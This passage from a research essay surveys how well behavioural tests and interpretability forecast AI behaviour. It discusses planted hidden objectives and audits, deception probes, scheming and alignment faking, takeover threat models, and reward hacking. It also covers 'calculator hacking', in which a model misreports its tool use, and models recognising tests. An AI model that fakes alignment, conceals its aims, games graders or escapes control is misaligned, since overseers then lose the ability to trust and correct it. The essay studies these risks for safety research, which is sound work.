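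The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed this test, but they had some of the same features. When the researchers multiplied the activations of these features by five, the models got far more of the "an" cases right. Judged by their scores alone, these models had an unreliable skill, but their internals contained the beginnings of the mechanism that works in the larger model. This suggests that internal evidence might help predict what the next model in a family can do. Hanna and Ameisen did not test this, since they examined all five models together.

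They found much less planning in couplets. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When they changed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, it produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the features caused the rhyme. To test whether the model had prepared for the rhyme, they removed the last word from lines written with and without the change, and had the altered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often, so the lines written with the change had not made that rhyme easier to reach. The model seems to write most of the line without a plan, then detect that the end is near and retrieve the sound it needs from earlier in the text. In a few couplets, larger models did seem to plan a short phrase such as "in the night".

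Another attempt to reproduce the Claude result shows how easily researchers can make mistakes here. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, originally reported a planning site like Claude's in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. According to a July 2026 correction, changes affected the rhyme at the last position in the prompt, just before the rhyme, but had no effect at the line break. An exploratory analysis had also read activations from the wrong point in the network.

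*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a larger follow-up, covered four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Jacopin activated the feature for a new rhyme word at a line break, and the model then wrote the whole next line. Gemma began the line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but still ended it on the original rhyme or on none. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", in a poem rhyming with "about".

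Another experiment, by Jacopin, avoided features altogether. It copied Gemma's entire internal state at the line break from one poem to another that was identical except for the word that set the rhyme. The rhyme changed to the first poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was copied, a difference within the range of chance. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The two states did differ, so the line break carried information about the rhyme, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme. The result covers only one small model, and Jacopin describes it as a limit to the Claude result, not a refutation.

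So models that all produce rhymes may do so in different ways, and someone who generalised from Claude to Gemma would have been wrong. The difference may not matter for predicting ordinary couplets, but it should matter when a rhyme word needs preparation early in the line, because a model that improvises will reach the end without a word that fits. Anyone could test this with difficult rhymes, without access to the activations.

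### Four teams and a planted aim

A planned rhyme takes effect at one word, a few words later. Hanna and Ameisen point out that researchers have done little to trace hidden goals that influence many actions without determining any single word. One way to study such a goal is to plant it in a model and see whether other people can find it, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

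The researchers began with reward models, which are automated graders that score a language model's answers during training. They invented 52 flaws that such graders supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on made-up documents describing the flaws and then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. The model also exploited flaws left out of this second stage. It had therefore learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed the graders would score highly. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

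Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders (which, like the transcoder used on Claude, break activations down into interpretable features), searches of the training data, and prompts designed to get past the model's concealment. The model had learned to conceal the aim only in its role as the assistant, so it could reveal the aim when someone had it write the user's side of a conversation.

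The result cannot show how much access to the model's internals contributed, although it is often taken as evidence for looking inside. The three teams that had the weights also had the training data, which contained documents describing the supposed flaws, and only four teams took part. The result does show why a forecaster would want to know the model's aim. An auditor who knew the aim and the list of flaws could have predicted behaviour that the model had never been rewarded for, whereas one who had only noticed odd habits, such as adding chocolate to unsuitable recipes, could not have predicted the next one.

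Later studies suggest that outsiders have a better chance of uncovering what a model hides. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. In most of their settings, the best way to uncover the secret was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue, which doesn't require studying the activations.

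Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared auditing tools more broadly by planting 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models and giving an AI investigator different sets of tools. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best on average with tools that used another model to generate many varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did little for the investigator, perhaps because it could not use their results well. Models that had learned the behaviour from made-up documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples, so the planted aim in the 2025 audit may have been easy to find.

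These audits support behavioural methods more strongly than the original contest did, at least for aims that affect replies to ordinary questions. They provide little evidence about an aim that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances. A proxy goal like CoinRun's might also be harder to find than a planted aim, because no document in the training data describes it.

### Whether probes work on new data

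A probe trained to detect lying or harmful intent on known examples faces its own distribution shift when an auditor uses it to monitor new ones. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a well-known failure of this kind. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones, using affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the classifiers did not work on negated sentences, so they had not learned to detect truth in general.

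Later work by Bürger and others suggested a cause. Language models seem to represent truth along two directions in activation space, one that applies to statements generally and another that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't tell the two apart. This is the same problem as the red doors, but in the probe's training data instead of the agent's. Including negated sentences in the training data separates the two directions. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that later research seems to have overcome many of the early problems.

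Other probes have transferred better. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers, then tried them on more realistic cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. With a threshold that raised a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, a probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still thought this too weak for a robust defence, because the probe might miss new kinds of deception or fail on a model that behaves differently.

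Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested detectors for harmful requests on kinds of prompt that were absent from the training examples (*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, 2025). Ordinary linear probes, which take little compute and use all the activations, did very well. Detectors that used a small number of sparse autoencoder features did worse. Many researchers had expected sparse autoencoders to transfer better, because a feature that represents a concept should be less likely to depend on accidents of the training examples. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

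Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which tested probes with scarce data, mislabelled examples and shifts between training and test data. Probes built on autoencoder features showed no consistent advantage over simpler methods. These results are about detecting a concept that researchers have already named. They are less informative about exploration, where an auditor doesn't know what to look for and might get ideas from a list of active features, as happened in the audit by Marks and colleagues.

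### The objection that mechanism needs behaviour

The philosophers Friedman and Duede argue that methods for examining a model's internal workings are "too fragile to reap the results we need" unless researchers tie them to behaviour in many contexts. They criticise the practice of finding an internal state, checking it against a list of features that beliefs, desires or intentions should have, and concluding that the model has a belief, desire or intention.

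They think that probes in particular are too coarse to rule out rival interpretations. A person may believe that a bridge is safe, or may merely accept it for practical purposes because there is no other way across. Both states guide action and can be equally present in familiar cases. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the context, since acceptance varies with what is at stake and belief responds to evidence. A probe that predicts whether a model treats a sentence as true does not show whether the model believes the sentence or merely accepts it. This matters for forecasting because a model that merely accepts a rule may drop it when the stakes change.

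Friedman and Duede make the same point about rhymes. Williams had argued that a model that has settled on "hat" as its rhyme is not committed to it as a person is committed to an intention, because the alternative "cat" still affects how it writes the line. They reply that people often carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open, so the influence of "cat" might be a sign of good planning. They conclude that studying the representations in isolation cannot settle the matter.

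Friedman and Duede take their remedy from a dispute in neuroscience. Some electric fish change their electrical signals when they meet another fish, to avoid jamming each other. Researchers mapped this response by applying signals to the whole body. They realised that prey produces signals that reach only a small part of the body only after watching the fish hunt. Tests with these narrower signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that nobody had known to look for. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompts, tools and length of a conversation, and running severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

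Some of this describes what mechanistic researchers already do. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effects of their interventions on the model's output as their most important check. Their experiment also bears on the plan B question. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote toward "habit", as one would expect from a system that keeps a second option ready. Finished couplets alone would not have shown this, because the model changed its ending only after the intervention. The example therefore supports combining behavioural and mechanistic evidence more than starting with behaviour.

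Friedman and Duede acknowledge a more serious difficulty for their position. We cannot necessarily infer that behaviour in one context will hold in another, and they regard the slow, cautious progress that follows as a virtue. That may be right for research, but a forecaster has to predict behaviour in a new setting before seeing it, and KataGo's weakness did not show up in its long public record. Observing more varied behaviour makes such surprises less likely, and so does explaining why the behaviour occurs, if the explanation holds beyond the cases it was based on.

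### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard point out that it is hard to say how finely to describe a goal when studying a model's internals. The same difficulty affects behavioural evidence. A tennis player may want to win a match, to win it by a wide margin, or to win it within an hour, and the player's behaviour in easy wins fits all three aims. More generally, adding a condition to any goal that consists of several conditions produces a slightly different goal.

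They add two difficulties that concern only internals. First, different networks, or different parts of one network, can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. Second, a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. A mouse may search only for something yellow, and this is a search for cheese only because the yellow thing in its maze is cheese. Nothing inside the mouse would then distinguish cheese from other yellow objects.

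To illustrate the first difficulty, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This was a hard test, because the classifier had to work across many separately trained networks. Most of the probes and interventions in the cases above work on the activations of a single network, where Mini and colleagues, for example, did find channels that track cheese. Giving each network a few examples from both tasks and checking its answers would also probably have been an easy way to identify its task. The experiment is therefore better evidence that goals are hard to read from weights than that networks lack goals.

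Rajcic and Søgaard allow that someone could accept their argument and still use measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided that the assumptions are clear. That is enough for a forecaster, who only needs to distinguish between goals that would lead to different behaviour. Marks and colleagues tested one such distinction in their audit. Both "exploit these particular flaws" and "exploit whatever flaws graders have" fitted the behaviour that the model had been rewarded for. On flaws it had not been rewarded for exploiting, the model's behaviour fitted the broader goal. Other questions remained open, such as whether the model would exploit a real flaw that it discovered for itself, and answering that would take another test.

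Instead of measuring goals, Rajcic and Søgaard propose observing systems in realistic simulations with other agents, where persistence or disregard for rules would show up without anyone having to identify a goal. They also give the main argument against this, which is that people will use AI agents in ways nobody can now foresee, so a simulation that is realistic today may not resemble the situations that matter later. Simulations therefore cover a limited range of situations, as do the prompts used to build an attribution graph and the examples used to train a probe.

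## Arguments about situations too dangerous to rehearse

Researchers can make simulations increasingly realistic, but they cannot safely give an AI system a real chance to seize power and watch what it does. In a 2025 essay on giving AI systems safe motivations, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "input" to mean a system's whole situation, and calls an input dangerous if one of the system's options has more than a trivial probability of permanently taking control away from humanity. All other inputs count as safe, including those of weak systems and those of powerful systems still confined to a test environment.

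The argument against trusting predictions about dangerous inputs has six steps.

1. At some point, people will run an AI system in situations where it could take control from them.
2. If the system does so, nobody can retrain it and try again.
3. So nobody can safely find out beforehand, by watching, what the system does with such a chance.
4. Any forecast must therefore rest on conduct in safe situations, or on knowledge of the system's internals or training.
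5. Dangerous situations differ from safe ones in at least whatever makes them dangerous.
6. A forecast therefore needs some reason to think that this difference will not change what the system does.

This does not imply that the system would use an opportunity to gain power. To argue that it would, Carlsmith adds that power helps with most goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence, and he sets conditions for it to apply. The system must plan coherently, using a world model that includes the effects of gaining power. It must care about results far enough ahead, because gaining power usually takes time. Its prospects from seeking power must also compare well with its alternatives. Most office workers with access to the accounts don't embezzle, partly because they have better options. Good evidence that a system does not plan far ahead would therefore remove much of the worry.

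The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. Carlsmith is confident that his friend Bob would not shoot him if he handed Bob a gun, although Bob has never had the chance. He bases this on Bob's past behaviour, what he knows of people in general and Bob's wish to stay out of prison. We routinely make such forecasts about people without examining their brains.

### The first critical try

The best-known and most pessimistic version of this argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He argues that people must get AI alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough that a mistake would kill everyone. He thinks people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that nearly all the danger comes from having only one try.

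Yudkowsky expects a system to gain new options at the same time as greater intelligence gives it new ways of thinking, so some problems may not appear at all in weaker systems. His example is a system that changes its behaviour to look better aligned than it is. If we guess that this problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of the problems will appear only after it does. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them in the right form and find solutions that still work later.

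As Yudkowsky says, the figure of one half comes from assuming ignorance, so it is not evidence about how many problems there are. Stakes also vary in degree, and in the incidents of 2026, covered in the next section, observers could watch systems misbehave outside a simulation and survive. Those incidents don't show what a system would do if it expected to win.

Answering Yudkowsky's version of the argument requires evidence that no new aim or way of thinking will appear as a system becomes more capable. Neither the weaker system's behaviour nor a study of its internals can provide that evidence. The account of the Sokoban network's weights helped to explain its play on larger boards because the weights stayed the same. If training changes the weights, researchers have to study the new network while it is still confined.

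### Four steps to a safe system

Carlsmith breaks the problem into four tasks, which he presents as a way of seeing its parts, not as a plan. First, developers must get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs. Second, they must make sure it isn't faking this to mislead them. Third, they must learn enough about how its behaviour on safe inputs carries over to dangerous ones to be confident that it will follow instructions there too. Fourth, the instructions must rule out seizing power. He considers this last task comparatively easy, since most reasonable instructions already forbid sabotage or escape.

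Behavioural evidence can show whether a system behaves well on safe inputs, provided that someone can judge the behaviour. A system learning to code may tamper with the tests that check its work, and if the tampering goes undetected, training rewards it. Judging gets harder as systems do work that people don't understand, and developers may then need help from weaker AIs that they trust, or some way to see the system's reasoning. Some safe inputs are also unavailable for testing, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer. Carlsmith thinks some failures on safe inputs are tolerable, because a system that cheats on tests will not necessarily try to take over the world.

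He worries most about faking, or scheming, which Hubinger and colleagues described as deceptive alignment. In an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is faking. A perfect faker passes every ordinary test, so even a million good results leave the figure at 10%. Now suppose testers stage fake opportunities to seize power, and a faker has a 5% chance of mistaking each one for real and acting on it. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing 100 of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A system that passed them all would have only about a 0.07% chance of being a faker.

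The forecast depends on the 5%. If the faker always recognises staged opportunities, the forecaster's estimate returns to 10%. A faker could also act on only a few of its apparent opportunities. If it acted on one in 100, ten staged opportunities would have a less than 10% chance of exposing it, but it would almost certainly act on at least one of a thousand real ones. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Nate Soares of MIRI objects that a simulation is only as good as the theory behind it. Developers may have a theory that the simulation matches the real case, but only the real case tests that theory.

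Detecting a faker also doesn't remove it, and training against whatever a detector finds may produce systems that are harder to detect. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes training on a detector from using it only to check whether a training method worked. The second use puts much less pressure on the system to evade the detector.

The missing premise is that the system behaves well because it values good behaviour or cares about people, and not as a means to something else. Mechanistic evidence could establish this directly. Behavioural evidence can establish it only if systems that fake good behaviour make mistakes, or if testers can change their incentives so that they benefit from showing their real aims. The probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested are a start because they caught most deceptive replies, but they were trained on examples of deception that researchers already knew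 about.

### Honest systems that still go wrong

A system that isn't faking may still behave differently when it has real power. Carlsmith gave three examples in a talk at the University of Texas at Austin in September 2025. Someone may sincerely believe they would never be corrupt as president, then act corruptly once in office. An AI may have avoided stealing only because every theft so far would have meant breaking a lock, then steal when it meets an electronic lock. An AI may behave well because of something like a belief that God will punish it, and later stop believing.

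Like the CoinRun agent, the AI that avoids breaking locks has an honest record that fits more than one rule. Examining its internals might show which feature of theft it avoids. In this case, a test with an electronic lock could show this equally well and would be safe, but somebody has to think of it.

Carlsmith also describes a case where it seems easy to predict what an AI will do in an untried situation. Developers train an AI not to press a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with almost any task. The AI can press the button in every training conversation, but the developers never let it talk to a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. When it first meets a Dolphins fan, it almost certainly won't press the button. The developers could check this by also excluding fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills from training, then seeing whether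 the AI presses the button when it meets them.

This works because a change of football team resembles other changes that developers can rehearse. A real chance at power may not resemble anything they can rehearse, and Carlsmith suspects that developers will always have to take some step they can't test in advance. He would at least avoid changing the system and its options at the same time. Giving a kind person a chance to rob you is less risky than giving them that chance after an untested drug has raised their intelligence. Developers should make a system more capable while it is confined, study it again, and only then widen its options.

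### What access to motivations would add

In his talk, Carlsmith said that we don't know how hard it is to make a powerful system reject such options. Today's kind of AI may or may not generalise favourably by default. If people could read a system's motivations from its internals, they could use those motivations to predict its behaviour on dangerous inputs, instead of inferring it from behaviour on safe ones, but they would still have to predict correctly. If they could also write motivations into the system, they would only have to choose good ones. Nobody can currently do either reliably, and very capable systems may think in concepts that people cannot understand.

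Even so, he expects a great deal from the study of behaviour. Psychologists can run only a few slow experiments on people, but researchers can test an AI on an enormous range of safe inputs and repeat the tests after every change to its training. He imagines a button that shows how the system behaves on all these inputs. With this much data, he thinks it may not be hard to trust a roughly human-level AI more than a person to turn down absolute power. He acknowledges that this is a low standard, because we shouldn't give a person absolute power either.

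The forecast also need not cover every input, because, as Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an AI needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. An AI with strong rules against certain acts might behave safely on those inputs even if its values were strange. But a system with a long-term aim might still find the nearest plan that its rules don't forbid, as the AI that avoids breaking locks would.

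### One record, several motivations

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed the behavioral selection model for reasoning about which motivations training produces. According to this model, training strengthens whatever inner patterns cause rewarded behaviour. The reward depends on what the system does, not why, so training preserves all motives that lead to the same conduct during training.

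Suppose an assistant that writes software earns reward when its code passes tests and a reviewer approves. At least four kinds of motivation would have earned it the maximum reward. The table shows the later behaviour that each predicts.

| What drives the assistant | A reviewer checks the work | It could fake test results unseen | It could escape the company's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what its developers intend | Good code | Good code | Stays |
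| Scoring well on the current task | Good code | Fakes the results | Stays, unless escape would raise the score |
| A long-term aim that requires staying in use | Good code | Good code, if it suspects a test | Escapes, if it expects to succeed |
| A collection of habits, each tied to a kind of situation | Good code | Depends on which habit applies | Depends on which habit applies |

The model still allows some forecasts. The assistant will keep writing good code where reviewers check it, whichever of these motivations it has. We can rule out motives that would have lowered its reward, such as a long-term aim pursued so impatiently that it missed deadlines. If the reward is wrong in a consistent way, we should expect the assistant to exploit the error. Ajeya Cotra's scenario, which *Two Tales of AI Takeover* retells, relies on this last point. A company trains a model called Alex with human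 raters who have predictable biases and sometimes reward dishonest answers. A model that works out what the raters will reward scores better than one that tries to do what its designers want.

Choosing among the remaining motivations requires judging which ones training produces most easily. Brown and Young estimated something like this for their maze agents, but they trained 298 of them, and training that many of the largest models would cost far too much. A well-designed test that convinces an assistant nobody will check the results could show whether it wants a high score or does what its developers intend. An assistant with a long-term aim might pass that test too, so only evidence from inside the model, or a mistake by the assistant, would identify it.

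*evhub's Shortform* compares training to a niceness exam that rewards high scorers, and doubts that such an exam would pick out people who are actually nice. One commenter replies that most people are bad at faking niceness, and that the comparison shows only that a good test can select a misaligned system, not that it probably will. Both objections seem right, and the second also applies to the table above, which lists possibilities but not how likely they are.

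### From flexible behaviour to long-term aims

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* accepts that AI systems will have goals in roughly Dennett's sense, since developers train them to work toward results and get around obstacles. But the takeover stories also depend on what the post calls Consequentialist Planning. This requires that training give the system preferences about outcomes that stay the same in every context and extend beyond the current training episode, and that the system plan to bring those outcomes about. The post argues that the case for this is unconvincing. A language model that works hard at whatever each prompt asks may plan well within every task and have no goals between tasks. Even for the Sokoban network, researchers found much stronger evidence of plans than of an objective represented separately from them.

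Mechanistic evidence of a long-term aim would have to show a lasting ranking of outcomes that the system uses across unrelated tasks. Testers could also look for behavioural evidence by repeatedly offering a system the chance to do slightly worse on one task in return for an advantage in a later, unrelated one. If it consistently accepted, that would be good evidence of a long-term aim. If it never did, that would be reassuring about most systems, but not about one that hides its aims during testing.

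Those who expect such aims often argue from simplicity and from counting. *Two Tales* presents Hubinger's case that "achieve this" is a simpler goal for a network to represent than "achieve this, but only until the task ends". The counting argument is that many misaligned goals would lead a clever system to behave well in training as a means to those goals, while there are few ways to value exactly what people value. Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that this counting does not support the conclusion. The same reasoning would predict that neural networks fail on nearly all new inputs, because far more of the networks that fit the training examples go wrong elsewhere than go right. Yet networks usually generalise well. Their reply weakens the claim that scheming is likely, but it doesn't show that the training record rules scheming out.

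### Whether values carry over as well as skills

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% in their essay *AI is easy to control*. They argue that developers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child, and that most children turn out fairly well even with less control. Developers can see and adjust every weight, choose everything the system reads, and reset its memory to repeat an experiment exactly. Belrose and Pope also argue that a secret murder plot would not survive training, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, would turn the circuitry behind it into something that improves performance.

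This last point is a claim about a model's internals, but it comes from knowledge of the training method, so using it doesn't require looking inside the model. Its weakness is that it applies only if the plot makes the model perform worse in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed with their maze agents that training can leave a wrong goal in place when correcting it would improve performance by less than training's margin of error. A plot that takes up little of a large network might survive in the same way. Researchers could study how much of this unused circuitry survives by planting harmless secrets in models and continuing to train them.

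In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes points out that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. He expects powerful AI to work more like a brain, learning continually as it acts, so an experiment on yesterday's system would not quite apply to today's. He finds many of the optimistic claims plausible if future systems resemble current language models, and many of the pessimistic ones too. He also distinguishes access to a network from understanding it, since anyone with a model's weights can inspect billions of numbers, but it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why the model answered "apple" and not "banana".

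Beren Millidge has argued that alignment is likely to generalise further than capabilities. He reasons that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, and that human writing is full of discussion of values, so a model should learn what people value early and thoroughly. Soares argues the opposite in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that at some point a system will begin to generalise far outside its training, and that its skills will carry over better than its alignment.

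The two sides are partly addressing different questions. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the main obstacle is training's preference for simple solutions, which helps "acting smart" carry over more than "acting aligned with human values", rather than an AI's mistakes about what its supervisors want. So a model may understand human values well, as Millidge expects, and still not act on them. Behavioural tests can establish that understanding, but the dispute is over whether it controls what the system does when it has other options. Interventions on activations could help test this by changing what the model represents as good and checking whether its choices follow.

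Current models follow their training in a very wide range of ordinary conversations, but the right prompt, known as a jailbreak, can make them ignore that training while keeping their skills. One commenter on Byrnes's post notes that a person, not the AI itself, has to carry out the jailbreak. Another commenter is very optimistic about systems not much smarter than the smartest people but worries about systems that are much smarter. The disagreement about roughly human-level systems is therefore smaller than the titles suggest.

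*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could refute. The objection has some force, because a theory should make predictions about less dangerous cases even if nobody can safely test the final one. For instance, if good conduct is often a means to an end, some systems should behave worse when they think nobody is watching. The next section covers measurements of this.

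### Aims that change under reflection

An AI that is honest, follows instructions and has no hidden plan may still change its aims by thinking about them. An agent on a long assignment has to keep track of what each subtask is for. When it finishes sorting product reviews, it recalls that it was doing this to compare products, and that it was comparing products because the user asked. It could then ask why it does what users ask. Its training gave it the habit of following requests, but no written reason for doing so.

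This kind of reasoning takes a system outside its training distribution even if its surroundings stay the same. The system may work out what its values imply by imagining cases it has never met, such as being in charge of everything. It might conclude that it should still be helpful, or that preventing harm matters most and people are safer if they have no choice. An agent with several aims and a lasting memory would have a reason to decide which aim matters most and protect it from later change, so an odd conclusion could become permanent.

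How likely this is depends on why the system follows instructions. If it behaves well out of habit, its reasoning may override the habit, whereas a value that it uses to judge its own conclusions should be more stable. Mechanistic evidence might distinguish the two, but no study in the earlier sections comes close to doing so.

Behavioural evidence is more promising here than for faking, because thinking about power doesn't carry the same dangers as having it. Testers could have a confined system reason about its goals for a very long time, in many different ways, and compare its behaviour before and after. In 2024 Lucassen and colleagues tested a related skill, whether models of the GPT-4 generation could move back up from a subtask to the goal it serves, but they did not ask the models to examine their highest goals. Tests of long reasoning could find the more common conclusions but not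 cover every line of thought, and a system that reached an unwelcome conclusion might leave it out of its written reasoning.

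## AI agents in safety tests and on real systems

Comparing a language model's pre-release test results with records of how it behaves with users shows how well the tests predicted its behaviour. A forecast may fail because the model receives far more queries after release, so that rare behaviour appears for the first time, or because it encounters situations unlike those in the tests. So far, forecasters have dealt with the increase in queries much better than with new situations.

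### More queries of the same kind

A typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed language models process billions a day. A clean test record is therefore weak evidence about behaviour that appears once in a million queries, just as KataGo's record in ordinary games was weak evidence about its rare weaknesses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to get more information from each query.

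A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the hundredth attempt. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that each fail to produce it on one attempt may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample of queries rises at a fairly predictable rate as the sample grows.

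1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular answer or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives a forecast for the worst of n queries.

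In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries works one time in 10,000 (10^−4) and the worst of 1,000 works one time in 1,000 (10^−3). The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. A straight line in step 3 means that it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 for 10,000 and about 1.69 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore work about 2% of the time, or about 20 times as often as the worst of the original 1,000.

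Jones and colleagues tested this on queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give developers false confidence.

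They also forecast choices that would increase a model's power, protect it from being switched off or copy it elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that give a model its role, such as a medical or sales assistant, and then answered multiple-choice questions under them. The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer under any prompt were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 where no prompt in the test sample had made that answer more likely than not.

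All of these forecasts assume that the queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the two distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model's replies. The method suits a crowd of people who each try something once, but not an attacker who learns from each refusal, as the adversary that beat KataGo learned from each game.

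### Replaying past conversations

A developer can make test queries realistic by taking them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Automated graders counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The researchers used these rates as forecasts and checked them after the release by running the same graders on real conversations.

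The study covered four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026 and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the measurements from real use, although they had improved the method after the model's release. Where they could make the comparison, replay predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual tests, which use conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them, predicted it for 7 of 13.

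The forecast that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one was harder to beat. Replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its overall score was no better. Its advantage was in the 11 categories where rates had changed a good deal, and it came closer in 8 of them.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 reply again to users' messages from its own period of use. This kept the topics and users the same, so any remaining error had to come from technical differences between the replay and the real product. These differences caused most of the largest errors, and without them no forecast would have been wrong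 by more than a factor of about 2.5.

This result counts against judging a shift by how different two situations look to a person. The technical set-up mattered more for the worst errors than a gap of several months between conversations, even though the gap seems like the bigger difference. Someone who compared only the topics of the conversations would have wrongly expected a good forecast for calculator hacking.

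Replay can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour nobody was tracking. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before that release. Williams and colleagues treat this as limited evidence because it involves only one fairly common behaviour they already knew about.

Replaying old conversations is less likely to reveal rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. OpenAI recommends its traditional tests for rare but severe risks and replay for the range of problems likely to occur in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results are not evidence that replay would stay reliable after a sudden, large change in what a model can do. Old conversations come from users who knew what the old model could do, so a new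 ability may attract requests that the replay does not contain.

Testing an unreleased tool-using agent on live systems might cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast, but the agent's next action depends on how those systems respond. In a study of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to pick out the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated session in 49.5% of pairs, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitator lacked this help. Rates of misbehaviour were also similar in the simulated and real sessions when the same model did the work.

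### When a model recognises a test

A second advantage of replay is that models rarely identify replayed conversations as tests. Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify a whole transcript as a test or as real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for what they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about the graders or overseers of its work.

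| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

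The first column shows that the model can nearly always tell a test from real use when asked. The clues are often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution". The other columns show how often the model raises the subject of testing unprompted. It did so far more often in alignment tests than in mathematics tests, so the alignment tests, which most need a natural response, were among the least likely to get one.

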